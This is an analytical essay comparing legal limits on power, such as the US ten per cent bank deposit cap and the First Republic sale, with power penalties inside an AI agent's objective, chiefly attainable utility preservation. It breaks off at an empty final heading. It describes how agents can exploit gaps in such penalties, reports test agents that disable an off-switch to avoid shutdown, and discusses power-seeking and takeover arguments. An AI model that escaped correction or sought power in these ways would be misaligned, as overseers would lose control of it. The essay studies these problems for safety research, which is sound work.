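# Legal caps on power and power penalties inside an AI's objective: where the analogy fails

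## What separates a legal cap from a penalty in the objective

Legal systems limit how much power one actor may accumulate. Constitutions restrict the number of terms a president may serve, competition authorities block mergers, and a US banking statute bars a bank from making acquisitions that would take it past ten per cent of the country's deposits. These are external caps, because someone other than the power holder measures the power and acts on a breach. Some AI safety researchers have proposed internal power penalties for artificial agents, which lower an agent's own score when its power changes or grows. Both caps and penalties discourage acquiring power, so it may seem that what lawyers and economists know about caps will also apply to penalties.

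Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whatever its holder wants. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so a law or formula has to use a numerical proxy, the measured power. For a bank, the proxy may be its share of deposits. For an AI agent, there are several candidates. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, discuss one called empowerment, which measures an agent's control over the future by the statistical dependence between its actions and its later observations. They reject it because its value depends on how a programmer encodes the actions. Their own measure is attainable utility, the best total score the agent could still reach if it switched to some other goal. A robot that breaks the expensive machine in a factory can no longer make most kinds of widget, so its attainable utility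 drops for many goals.

An objective is the quantity that designers build or train an AI system to maximize. A power penalty subtracts the measured change in power, multiplied by a penalty weight λ, from that quantity. The weight sets how much reward the system loses per unit of change.

### Becker's calculation

The standard economic account of why people respect legal limits comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Offenders, on this account, have the same basic motivation as everyone else and face different benefits and costs. If Y is the income from the offence, f the money value of the punishment and p the probability of conviction, the expected utility is

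EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y),

where U converts money into satisfaction. For a risk-neutral offender, who regards a one-in-four chance of losing 300 as no better or worse than a certain loss of 75, the expression shrinks to Y − p · f. Leaving other opportunities aside, the breach pays when the gain exceeds the probability of detection times the fine. (Becker's p is the probability of conviction; detection here means detection that ends in a sanction.)

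If a breach gains the offender 100 and the fine is 300, a detection probability of 0.25 makes the expected fine 75, so the offender gains 25 on average. At a probability of one third, the expected fine equals the gain. Above one third, the offender loses money on average. At 0.4, for example, the expected fine is 120. A regulator who cannot raise detection above 0.25 has to set the fine above 400 to make the breach unprofitable.

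The legal reference site FindLaw gives a similar calculation, but its aim is to make the expected fine equal the harm. If an act does $1,000 of damage and the authorities catch a quarter of offenders, the optimal fine is $4,000. Under that rule, a person whose gain exceeds the harm will go ahead despite the fine, and the economists who favour the rule think he should. Legislators usually want a cap to hold however much the actor stands to gain, so the fine has to depend on the offender's profit, which the regulator may not know.

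The detection gap is the difference between the number of breaches that occur and the number that draw a sanction. It exists because catching people costs money. In Becker's model, the cost of enforcement rises with both the probability of conviction, p, and the number of offences. US police and courts cost more than $3 billion in 1965, and for seven major felonies the average was about $500 per reported offence. Since raising the severity of punishment, f, costs less than raising p, Becker recommends that, if offenders are risk-neutral, society let p fall close to zero and raise f until the product of the two deters enough people.

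Becker's evidence did not fit such offenders. Estimates from US state data showed crime responding more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment, which in his framework means that offenders like risk. Imprisonment also prevents some crime without requiring any calculation from the offender because, as Becker notes, a person in prison cannot commit the offence again while he is there.

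### The same sum inside the machine

A power penalty in the objective has no detection probability, because the agent's own scoring applies it every time. But it applies only to the share of a power gain, m, that the formula measures. If an act brings a task reward of 100 and raises the agent's real power by 300 units, the penalty is λ · m · 300. With λ = 1, the numbers are the same as they were for the fine.

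| | External cap | Internal power penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The act pays when | gain > p × fine | gain > λ × m × change in power |
| A case where it pays | 100 > 0.25 × 300 | 100 > 1 × 0.25 × 300 |
| Break-even point | p = 1/3 | m = 1/3 |
| Why the charge falls short | Detection is costly and offenders hide | The formula leaves some power out |

The shortfall in the right-hand column is the measurement gap. It has the same effect in the arithmetic as the detection gap, but more police would not close it, because it comes from how the measure is defined.

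Turner and colleagues found an instance in their own design. One of their test environments is a small grid in which the agent shuts down unless it disables an off-switch within the first two time steps. Suppose the formula tracks a single other goal, "remain switched on", which gives a reward of 1 per step, and discounts each later step by a factor of 0.996. Staying on indefinitely is worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250, and being shut down is worth nothing, so the penalty for disabling the switch should be 250. But the formula compares disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step, and an agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch on the next. Waiting is therefore worth 249, so the penalty before scaling is 1, which is only 1/250 of the change. The version of their agent that learns by trial and error, without a model of what its actions lead to, failed this test.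 They propose simulating several steps ahead and comparing a future in which the agent is running with one in which it is off.

The two gaps also differ when the act is repeated. An offender who breaches a cap a hundred times at p = 0.25 should expect about twenty-five sanctions, and the first will probably bring closer scrutiny. An agent that finds a type of act with m = 0 can repeat it a hundred times and incur no penalty. Raising λ does not help, since it multiplies zero, so the gap remains until a designer rewrites the formula.

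The penalty weight λ is also no substitute for a threshold. A cap allows everything up to the threshold and forbids everything above it, while a penalty applies from the first unit and forbids nothing. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, gives an example in which the loss falls along the arc of a circle as the restricted quantity rises, so that a quantity of ε gives a loss of √(1 − ε²). If the designer wants to allow at most 0.1, no weight will put the minimum there. With a weight of 0.9 the minimum is at 1, and with a weight of 1.1 it is at 0. A suitable weight does exist for a curve that bends the other way, but a designer seldom knows the shape in advance.

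A penalty sets no firm limit, but it covers cases that nobody thought to write down. Turner and colleagues considered constrained methods, which maximise reward subject to fixed limits, but set them aside because a designer may be unable to list every limit that matters. That is a fair reason, and legislators have the same problem.

### Four places for a rule

So far we have described the penalty only as being "in the objective". In a real system, a rule about power can be in at least four places, and the calculation above fits only the first well.

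The rule may be part of the objective that the system maximises while it runs. Most of the agents Turner and colleagues tested were planners of this kind. Each had a perfect model of its grid, searched nine steps ahead and chose the actions with the best penalised score. How closely such an agent's behaviour follows the formula depends only on the quality of its search.

The penalty may instead be part of the reward used in training. Designers then use that reward to score the system's behaviour, adjust the system based on the score, and usually stop computing it once training ends. After that, the system runs as those adjustments left it.

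A third option is a written instruction, such as a line in a language model's prompt telling it not to open accounts it does not need. This works only to the extent that earlier training produced a system that follows instructions, including this one when it conflicts with the task.

Finally, built-in limits are checks outside the objective that block an act regardless of how it would affect the agent's score. For example, payment software can refuse any transfer above a fixed sum. These limits have no penalty weight λ, so the agent can't trade them off against reward, though an agent that is good at searching may find a way around the check.

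A legal sanction comes from outside the system and is in none of these places. It changes behaviour only if the system already has something inside it that gives it a reason to avoid the sanction.

Training a system with a penalty on power does not guarantee that it will come to dislike power. Training strengthens whatever internal tendencies produced the rewarded behaviour, and several quite different tendencies may produce the same behaviour on the training examples. An agent penalised for disabling its off-switch might acquire an aversion to escaping correction, but if the switch was always red, it might equally acquire an aversion to touching red squares. Agents with these two aversions would earn identical scores until the switch changed colour.

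*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines goal misgeneralisation as occurring when a proxy goal encourages the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour in new environments. The standard example, recounted in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), is a game-playing agent trained on levels where a coin always lay at the far end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran competently to the far end. The same paper reports a similar result in a language model, which learned to choose position A because the correct answer was there in every training question, even though the reward was accurate for all of them.

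A penalty added late in training has a further problem, because the system may already have goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then put the agents in mazes with pairs of objects and recorded which object each agent reached first. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Agents kept the values they learned in the first stage through the second, even for features that the second target lacked. Where the two targets shared a feature, agents came to value the second target's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Swapping the order of the stages could significantly change what an agent pursued.

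None of these agents was trained with a power penalty, and navigating a maze of crosses and diamonds is very different from what a commercial language model does. But if the pattern holds more widely, adding a penalty in the last stage of training is a poor way to remove power-seeking learned in earlier stages.

Researchers disagree about how far the general point extends. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, sets out the two positions. Turner, the first author of the attainable-utility paper, has since argued that the conditions under which a trained agent makes reward its goal are too narrow to matter for powerful future systems. The writer Gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Much depends on the kind of system. A planner that computes the penalised score before each move has that score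 as its target by construction. Whether the score is also the target of a neural network that no longer receives it is an empirical question, and Becker's sum with λ and m may describe the training process but not the agent.

### Bostrom's division

In chapter 9 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early statement of the contrast between outside pressure and inner goals. He sorted proposals for controlling an advanced AI into two families. Capability control restricts what the AI can do, and motivation selection works "by influencing what the AI wants to do", in the words of the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Motivation selection method*. A power penalty that truly governs the system's choices is a form of motivation selection. Bostrom classed what he called incentive methods as capability control. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide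 to the chapter, these methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperation is in its interest, much as punishment and social repercussions do for people.

Bostrom's most worked-out incentive method relies on deterrence. The AI's final goal is to receive "reward tokens", secret number sequences that its human overseers hold and will destroy if it misbehaves. The first token carries 99 per cent of all the utility the AI can ever get, the second carries 99 per cent of the remainder, and so on. If defecting brings at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next token and cooperating keeps the risk below 1 per cent, a utility-maximising AI cooperates. Because the discount is so steep, an extra percentage point of risk on the first token reduces its expected utility by about as much as all the later tokens together are worth, and the AI can expect most of those by cooperating anyway. In Becker's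 terms, Bostrom has made the punishment, f, so large that a tiny difference in its probability, p, is enough to deter the AI.

Bostrom himself doubted that the token scheme would hold. The AI might come to distrust the people who administer the tokens, or fear that others will replace them, and take dangerous precautions. The overseers might also be unable to tell whether its work was good for them. A commentary on the chapter from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies adds that incentive methods seem to overlap with motivation selection. The token scheme supports this, because it works only on an AI that already wants tokens, and somebody has to instil that want, whereas a legislator who fines a company can assume that the company already wants money.

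The economist Robin Hanson, whose view *Superintelligence 13* also reports, puts more faith in outside institutions. He argues that having the right values matters less than membership in the institutions through which people already keep the peace, and that people trust their neighbours for this reason, without being sure that they share the same values. The argument is strongest where AI systems resemble the neighbours. Five factors bear on how closely they do:

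- *Speed* is how many consequential actions a system can take before a person or an institution is able to respond.
- *Scale* is how large an effect a single system can have, or how many resources it can command, at one time.
- *Copying* is the running of many instances of one model, where an instance is a single running copy.
- *Legal personhood* is the status of being able to own property, hold duties, sue and be sued in one's own name.
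- *Optimisation strength* is how thoroughly a system searches for actions that raise its score.

Legal personhood can be partial. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey human laws. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies the proposal's central innovation as "legal actorship", under which an agent would have legal duties without the full rights of a person.

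Optimisation strength is also a matter of degree, and researchers can roughly gauge it in language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes experiments that use the KL divergence, a statistical measure of how far the optimised model's outputs have drifted from those of the original. Optimisation strength matters for the measurement gap because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, strong optimisation can select the cases in which a stand-in measure differs from what it is meant to measure. The share m in the calculation above can therefore fall as the agent's search improves.

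## The ten per cent deposit limit on US banks

Before 1994, a bank holding company (a company that owns one or more banks) could buy a bank in another state only if that state's statutes expressly allowed it. The Riegle-Neal Act of that year let the Federal Reserve Board approve such purchases regardless of state law. Congress also capped these purchases to keep a few companies from buying most of the country's banks.

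The ceiling is in title 12, section 1842(d), of the U.S. Code. The Federal Reserve Board may not approve an interstate acquisition if the applicant already controls, or would control afterwards, "more than 10 percent of the total amount of deposits of insured depository institutions" in the country. These institutions are banks and savings associations whose deposits the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures up to $250,000, but deposits above that amount also count towards the ceiling. The applicant's share includes the deposits of every affiliate, so a holding company can't avoid the limit by spreading its deposits over several subsidiaries. Because the rule covers deposits the applicant already controls, a company over ten per cent may not make even a small interstate acquisition. A second limit, of 30 per cent, applies within each state, though a state may permit more.

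The Board can check a purchase against the limit before it happens, because buying a bank without the Board's prior approval is unlawful. When a buyer applies, the Board notifies the state supervisor or, for a national bank, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The supervisor normally has 30 days to respond, and if it objects in writing, the Board must hold a hearing before it grants or denies the application. The Board also considers competition and the buyer's finances, management and record against money laundering. If the Board fails to act within 91 days of receiving the complete record, the application counts as granted. When a bank is about to fail, the Board can skip the notice and the hearing and decide at once.

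Congress tightened these rules in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. An interstate buyer must now be "well capitalized and well managed", where "adequately" used to be enough, and the Board must consider whether a deal would concentrate risk in the financial system. *Bank Mergers Under The Riegle-Neal Act* (2026), by the law firm Duane Morris, points out that Riegle-Neal does not cover savings associations. Dodd-Frank extended the deposit limit to interstate purchases of these associations and added a separate limit on a financial firm's consolidated liabilities, which include borrowed money as well as deposits.

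The ten per cent limit also applies when two banks from different states merge directly. Under that provision of the U.S. Code (2020), the "responsible agency", which for a national bank is the OCC, decides whether to approve the merger.

### Growth that needs no permission

All these limits apply to acquisitions. Section 1842(d) does not require a bank to give up deposits or turn customers away, so a bank may pass ten per cent by attracting savers. Suppose a country's insured institutions hold $1,000 billion in deposits and Bank A holds $90 billion of them. The other banks in the table are in other states.

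| What Bank A does | Its deposits afterwards | Its share | Does the cap block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a healthy bank with $20 billion | $110 billion | 11% | Yes |
| Wins $20 billion from its rivals' customers instead | $110 billion | 11% | No, and it needs no approval |
| Then buys a healthy bank with $1 billion | $111 billion | 11.1% | Yes |
| Or then buys a failing bank with $30 billion | $140 billion | 14% | Not if the regulator grants an exception |

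In the first two rows, the same bank ends up with the same share. If the worry is that a bank has become too large to fail safely, how it reached that size should not matter. There is still a reason to treat the two cases differently, because a limit on growth would force a bank to turn away savers who prefer it to its competitors.

The largest banks have passed the threshold. Kirkel (2023), in *Lawmakers ask how big is too big for US banks*, gives FDIC figures for 31 March 2023 that put JPMorgan Chase at 11.81 per cent of deposits, Bank of America at 11 per cent and Wells Fargo at 8.02 per cent. She attributes JPMorgan's position to organic growth. According to Fortune's *The 1994 regulatory loophole that led to Jamie Dimon’s First Republic coup* (2023), all three have been over the limit since 2014, partly because of banks they bought during the financial crisis. The FDIC figures contradict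 this for Wells Fargo in 2023, but crisis purchases still matter because the exception that permits them gives banks a way past the cap besides organic growth.

### The purchase of First Republic

On 1 May 2023 California's financial regulator closed First Republic Bank and appointed the FDIC as receiver, to take over the failed bank and sell what it could. The FDIC announced a sale to JPMorgan Chase the same morning. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Announces that JPMorgan Chase Assumes All Deposits of Failed First Republic* (2023), JPMorgan took on about $92 billion of deposits and $173 billion of loans, and all 84 First Republic branches opened that day as JPMorgan branches.

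JPMorgan held nearly 12 per cent of deposits, so it could not have bought a healthy Californian bank. But the regulator "may approve" a purchase regardless of the ten per cent limit if the bank being bought is "in default or in danger of default", or if the FDIC assists the purchase.

The FDIC and the OCC, not the Federal Reserve, made the decision. *Playing the Blame Game*, a bankregblog commentary on the affair, describes the sequence. The FDIC ran an auction and determined that JPMorgan's bid met the least-cost test, a legal duty to resolve a failed bank in the way that costs the deposit insurance fund least. The OCC, as the main federal regulator of JPMorgan's national bank, then approved the purchase under the Bank Merger Act.

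In the 1980s regulators often kept troubled banks open, and in many cases the eventual losses grew. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) recounts that Congress responded in 1991 with the least-cost test, which made the FDIC minimise cost rather than weigh it against other goals. Todd Phillips of the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, told Kirkel that this duty had decided the sale of First Republic. As he understood it, the second-best bid was "not that much worse", but the FDIC had to take the cheapest one and could not consider that it was making JPMorgan bigger. He gave no figures, so it is hard to say how much more a smaller buyer would have cost the fund. He is right about the law, because Congress had told the FDIC to minimise cost and had left the question of size to another agency that received the deal after the auction.

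Critics attacked both the result and the OCC's reasoning. At a Senate hearing on 18 May, Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned Michael Hsu, the acting head of the OCC, about his approval of the deal. *At Hearing, Senator Warren Warned of Heightened Risk of Concentration* (2023), a release from her office, complains that the deal made America's largest bank $200 billion larger. In a letter to Hsu and the Treasury Secretary, the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform (2023) disputed the OCC's finding that the purchase added no risk to the financial system, basing its objection on the score that regulators use to identify globally important banks. Thomas Hoenig, a former vice-chair of the FDIC, worried that if more large regional banks fail and only the giants can buy them, each failure will concentrate the industry further.

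JPMorgan Chase (2023) defended the purchase as the outcome of a competitive auction that kept down the cost to the insurance fund and protected every depositor, insured or not. It added that the government had not needed the systemic risk exception, the emergency power that lets the FDIC depart from the least-cost test. Two months earlier, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, the FDIC had used that power to guarantee their uninsured deposits, at an estimated cost of $16.7 billion, and had charged 110 other banks to refill the fund. A buyer willing to take on all the deposits was therefore valuable to the regulators. The sale still involved public support. Representative Stephen Lynch later told the House that the FDIC had agreed to absorb 80 per cent of credit losses.

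### The limit in 2026

The cap and its exception are still law. In June 2023 a Senate committee adopted an amendment by Senator J.D. Vance that would have removed the exception unless the over-limit bank was the only bidder, but the statute did not change. Lynch introduced a similar bill, the Failing Bank Acquisition Fairness Act, in December 2025. The House passed it on 14 July 2026 with the two-thirds majority required under its fast-track procedure. The text, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), would let a regulator waive the limit only if no bank under the cap has made a qualified bid and there is "clear and convincing evidence" that the deal is necessary to prevent significant economic disruption or harm to financial stability. The regulator would also have to justify each waiver to Congress within 30 days.

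A less prominent clause would address Phillips's complaint by requiring the FDIC to exclude from its least-cost comparison any bid that would breach a concentration limit. French Hill, the Republican who managed the debate, said this was needed because the largest banks can always offer a dollar more than anyone else, which is enough to win under the present test. With those bids excluded, the insurance fund may sometimes get less for a failed bank. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and Modern Action's *Contact Congress about H.R. 6556*, a page that tracks it, lists no later step.

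### What the cap depends on

The deposit limit restrains banks only because of several conditions outside the rule itself. One is that a capped bank still wants to grow. JPMorgan was well over the ten per cent limit and still bid for First Republic, in what one analyst thought might be its best deal in decades. A bank like that loses something it values when a deal is refused. The FDIC's auctions also depend on this desire to grow, since they need willing buyers.

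The limit also requires someone outside the bank to measure its share of deposits. The FDIC compiles the deposit figures, and the Board must reject any applicant that does not give adequate assurances that it will supply the information needed to enforce the law. Deposit share can still be a poor measure of power. Katie Cox, who oversaw mergers at the Federal Reserve for more than 20 years, told Kirkel that nobody did empirical work to justify ten per cent in 1994, when no bank held even five. She added that the national total leaves out Americans' deposits at digital banks based abroad. Keith Noreika, a former acting head of the OCC, would also count competition from technology companies and private lenders. Both omissions imply that the official share overstates a large bank's power. But Americans for Financial Reform worried about a bank's importance to the rest of the financial system,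 which may be greater than its deposit share suggests.

Because approval comes before the act, the cap hardly needs Becker's calculation of fines and detection. Nobody can take over a bank in secret, and a refused merger does not have to be undone. Prior approval depends on officials having time to read an application. Securities trading is too fast for that, so machines have to enforce some of its limits. Time can be short in banking too. Hill reminded the House that regulators usually have from Friday evening to Monday morning to sell a failed bank. For ordinary mergers, the 91-day rule treats an application as approved if officials do not respond in time. *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FDIC has proposed a shorter limit of 21 days for certain small mergers it reviews, which would then count as approved unless the agency asked for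 more information.

Exceptions depend on officials' judgment, and the law can make them easy or hard to use. One agency can waive the deposit limit for a failing bank, but an exception to the least-cost test requires written recommendations from two-thirds of the boards of both the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, and the agreement of the Treasury Secretary after consulting the President. Even with those requirements, officials used the least-cost exception beyond its purpose. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress clearly meant it for closing failed banks, but none of its five uses in 2008 and 2009 involved a bank in FDIC receivership, and two supported programmes open to healthy banks. In 2010 Congress restricted the exception to receiverships. An exception that officials can use too broadly in a crisis may still be better than none, because a deposit cap without one could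 have left First Republic with fewer potential buyers when regulators most needed one.

Courts can review those officials' decisions. Under the U.S. Code's *Bank Holding Companies* (2021) chapter, a party harmed by a Board order can challenge it in a federal court of appeals. This protects a bank from an arbitrary refusal, and in some proceedings a competitor can also seek review as a "person aggrieved". Review is much less useful after a weekend rescue, because the buyer would already be running the branches by the time judges could hear a case.

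Finally, a legislature can rewrite the cap, and the banks under it can lobby for a change. Noreika observed in 2023 that executives at the largest banks had not lobbied to raise the ten per cent limit, perhaps because they could already expand through their own growth and by buying failing banks. The industry does take positions on merger law more broadly. A week after passing Lynch's bill, the House voted 270 to 155 for the Main Street Capital Access Act, which would let regulators approve certain bank mergers without first determining whether they were anticompetitive. PYMNTS's *House Approves Relaxed Regulations for Community Banks* (2026) reports that the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, backed the act, while 28 labour, consumer and community organisations urged members to vote against it.

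## Attainable utility preservation, a penalty on the agent's own power

The ten per cent limit works because the FDIC counts deposits and a regulator can refuse a purchase before it happens. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, instead builds the measurement into an artificial agent's own score, which falls when the agent changes how well it could pursue other goals.

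Turner began with side effects, such as broken equipment, rather than power. He and his colleagues pictured design as a series of rounds in which designers write a reward function, watch what the agent does and correct the function. Mistakes in an early round do little lasting harm if the agent can still do the right thing once the designers have worked out what that is. Since nobody knows the right goal in advance, the agent should keep its ability to pursue many goals roughly unchanged.

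That ability is close to what power means here. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proved that under fairly broad conditions most reward functions have an optimal policy that avoids deactivation, because a running agent has more options than one that is off. He also predicted that most goals would give a highly intelligent agent a reason to take over the world. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions a step between the theorem and the prediction. Turner and his co-authors had conjectured, without an extended argument, that agents that avoid shutdown will go on to accumulate resources at others' expense. So the theory supports concern about resistance to shutdown better than concern about unlimited accumulation.

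### How the penalty is calculated

The designer writes the task reward and then adds a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are goals the agent never has to pursue. In the first experiments a computer generated them at random, giving every state of the environment a number between 0 and 1. Before acting, the agent estimates how well it could do on each auxiliary goal after the action, and how well it could do after standing still. The penalty adds up the differences:

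R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / Scale(s)) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

- *s* is the current state of the environment and *a* is the action under consideration.
- *R(s, a)* is the task reward, and *R_AUP(s, a)* is what remains of it after the penalty.
- *∅* is the null action, which means doing nothing for one step.
- *Qᵢ(s, a)* is the total reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal *i*, with later rewards discounted, if it took action *a* now and from then on pursued only goal *i*, as well as possible.
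- *Σᵢ* adds the differences over all the auxiliary goals. The vertical bars remove the sign, so gains and losses count alike.
- *Scale(s)* is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), the total the agent could attain on the auxiliary goals after doing nothing.
- *λ* is the penalty weight, which is zero or more. Turner and colleagues read it loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be.

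Suppose a warehouse robot has to deliver a parcel. Route A is the ordinary corridor and earns a reward of 10. Route B is quicker and earns 12, but on the way the robot picks up a master key that opens every room. The robot also has three auxiliary goals. For simplicity, each route counts as a single action.

| Auxiliary goal | Value after doing nothing | After route A | After route B |
|---|---|---|---|
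| Be in the storeroom | 2.0 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Be at the loading dock | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Stack boxes | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Total change, ignoring sign | 0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

The scale is the sum of the values after doing nothing, which is 5. Route A therefore scores 10 − 0.1λ and route B scores 12 − 0.8λ. The scores are equal when 0.7λ = 2, so the robot takes route B until λ exceeds about 2.86.

Every change along route B is a gain. If the formula counted only losses, it would not penalize picking up the master key, but it would still slightly penalize taking the ordinary corridor. Turner and colleagues had in mind a more serious case, in which an agent that expects people to shut it down can hide to preserve its ability to do almost anything. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

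Dividing by the scale makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant, since doubling them all doubles the top and bottom of the fraction. The units of the task reward still matter. If the two routes earned 100 and 120, the robot would switch routes at λ = 28.6, so we can't judge how cautious an agent is from λ unless we also know its rewards.

### A price with no forbidden zone

Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) distinguishes sanctions from prices. In the website Living Economics' summary, a sanction makes an actor's costs jump at the edge of a forbidden zone, while a price causes no such jump. Most people obey a reasonable standard backed by a reasonable sanction, so lawmakers may do better to focus on where the edge lies than on the exact severity of the punishment. Some people still treat sanctions as prices and, much like Becker's offender, discount the penalty by the chance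 of getting caught.

The AUP penalty is a price. It has no edge, and an agent that maximises the score has no habit of obedience to make up for a badly chosen λ. In the warehouse the level of λ decides everything:

| λ | Score of route A | Score of route B | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | Takes B |
| 2 | 9.8 | 10.4 | Takes B |
| 3 | 9.7 | 9.6 | Takes A |
| 15 | 8.5 | 0 | Takes A |
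| 101 | −0.1 | −68.8 | Stands still |

At λ = 3 the robot leaves the key alone, but a change in the rewards or the available routes can reverse that. If a customer's deadline raises the reward for route B to 13, its score becomes 10.6 and the robot takes it. If somebody blocks the corridor, the robot takes route B even at its old reward, because its score of 9.6 is higher than the score for doing nothing. A rule forbidding any shift above 1 would have kept the robot off route B in both cases.

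A high enough weight can make the penalty work like a limit. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove two results about penalties of this form. First, if every action except the default carries some penalty, there is a weight above which the agent always chooses the default. That weight is the largest ratio of gain to penalty among the available actions, which is route A's 10/0.1, or 100. The second result is more useful. If no action can beat the default by more than G, and every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ, then any weight of G/κ or more rules out the harmful actions. With G = 12 and κ = 0.8, that threshold is 15, and at that weight the robot still delivers parcels by route A.

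The designer needs to know the most the agent could ever gain, which is the same information a regulator needs to set a deterrent fine. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) addresses this by capping the task reward. The agent's score has five terms: deference to humans, keeping the off-switch usable, truthfulness, low impact (a version of AUP) and the task. Nayebi sets the weights far enough apart that no task reward can compensate for a breach of a higher term. The score is still a weighted sum, but it behaves much more like a ranking of rules than a set of penalties the agent can trade against reward. Nayebi acknowledges that the guarantee also depends on how accurately the agent has learned each term.

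### Tests on small grids and in the Game of Life

The 2019 experiments used five small grids, each with one side effect to avoid. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and it earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square or, in the vase grid, for rescuing the vase. The researchers deducted 2 from its performance score if it caused the side effect, but the agent never observed that deduction. It had 30 random auxiliary goals, a λ of 0.67 and 6,000 practice episodes to learn the auxiliary values. Turner and colleagues compared the full method with versions that each changed one design choice, with an ordinary agent that had no penalty, and with relative reachability, a rival method that penalises only losses in the states an agent can still reach.

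| Grid | Side effect to avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | No penalty |
| Damage | Bumping into a pacing person | No penalty |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | No penalty; relative reachability; AUP without a model; AUP counting only losses; AUP comparing with the starting state |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt to break | Relative reachability; AUP comparing with never having acted |
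| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | AUP comparing with the starting state |

The full version, a planner with a perfect model, passed all five. In Correction this meant giving up the reward of 1, because the agent could reach the goal only by disabling the switch. The failures come mostly from what the agent compares the world with. An agent that compares it with the starting state will stop a pallet because the pallet is moving. If the agent compares it with a world in which it never acted, a rescued vase counts as a change while it stays whole, so the agent collects its reward and puts the vase back. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass every grid too if it were modified to use their comparison and count gains. The results are therefore better evidence for those two choices than for attainable utility as a measure.

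The grids also showed that the agent can incur the full penalty for finishing its job. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could attain nothing on any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equalled the scale it was divided by, so the reward for finishing was 1 − λ. No agent finished when λ was above 1. The version without a model left the off-switch alone only when λ was above 1, so the designer had to choose between an agent that accepts shutdown and one that finishes its job.

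More encouragingly, five random auxiliary goals were enough. If an agent's ability to pursue one goal were mostly unrelated to its ability to pursue another, a designer would have to generate an enormous number of goals before one happened to resemble the true objective.

These grids had dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test environment and said that AUP and relative reachability needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. An agent moves through the grid creating or destroying cells for reward, and it can disturb nearby patterns just by approaching them. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells, which the task reward ignores, end up from where they would have been without the agent.

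*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP there with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward each action made attainable, and the remaining 3.9 million training on the penalised reward while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. This version divided the penalty by the number of auxiliary goals and had no scale term. The paper mainly compared AUP with PPO, a standard training algorithm, on the task reward alone.

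| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 27.8% | Higher than PPO's |
| Remove red cells | About three quarters | Similar |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

The researchers averaged results over five random seeds for each set of levels and tested the agents on the levels they had trained on. An agent with a cruder penalty, on any cell that differed from its starting value, caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. AUP's advantage is clearest in the fourth task, where the world changes by itself and the agent with the crude penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing. The size of AUP's advantage is less certain. In a separate set of runs on the easy task, AUP with its default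 settings still caused just over half the side effects that PPO did.

Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving, as expected from the result about a large enough weight. The results with four and eight auxiliary goals surprised the researchers, because more goals had meant fewer side effects on the small grids.

Neither study provides much evidence about power in the wider sense. SafeLife counts green cells, and only the Correction grid gave an agent the chance to escape human control. The SafeLife penalty was also part of a training reward, which may leave the trained agent with no aversion to gaining power. In his thesis, Turner wrote that he had no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

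### What recent work has changed

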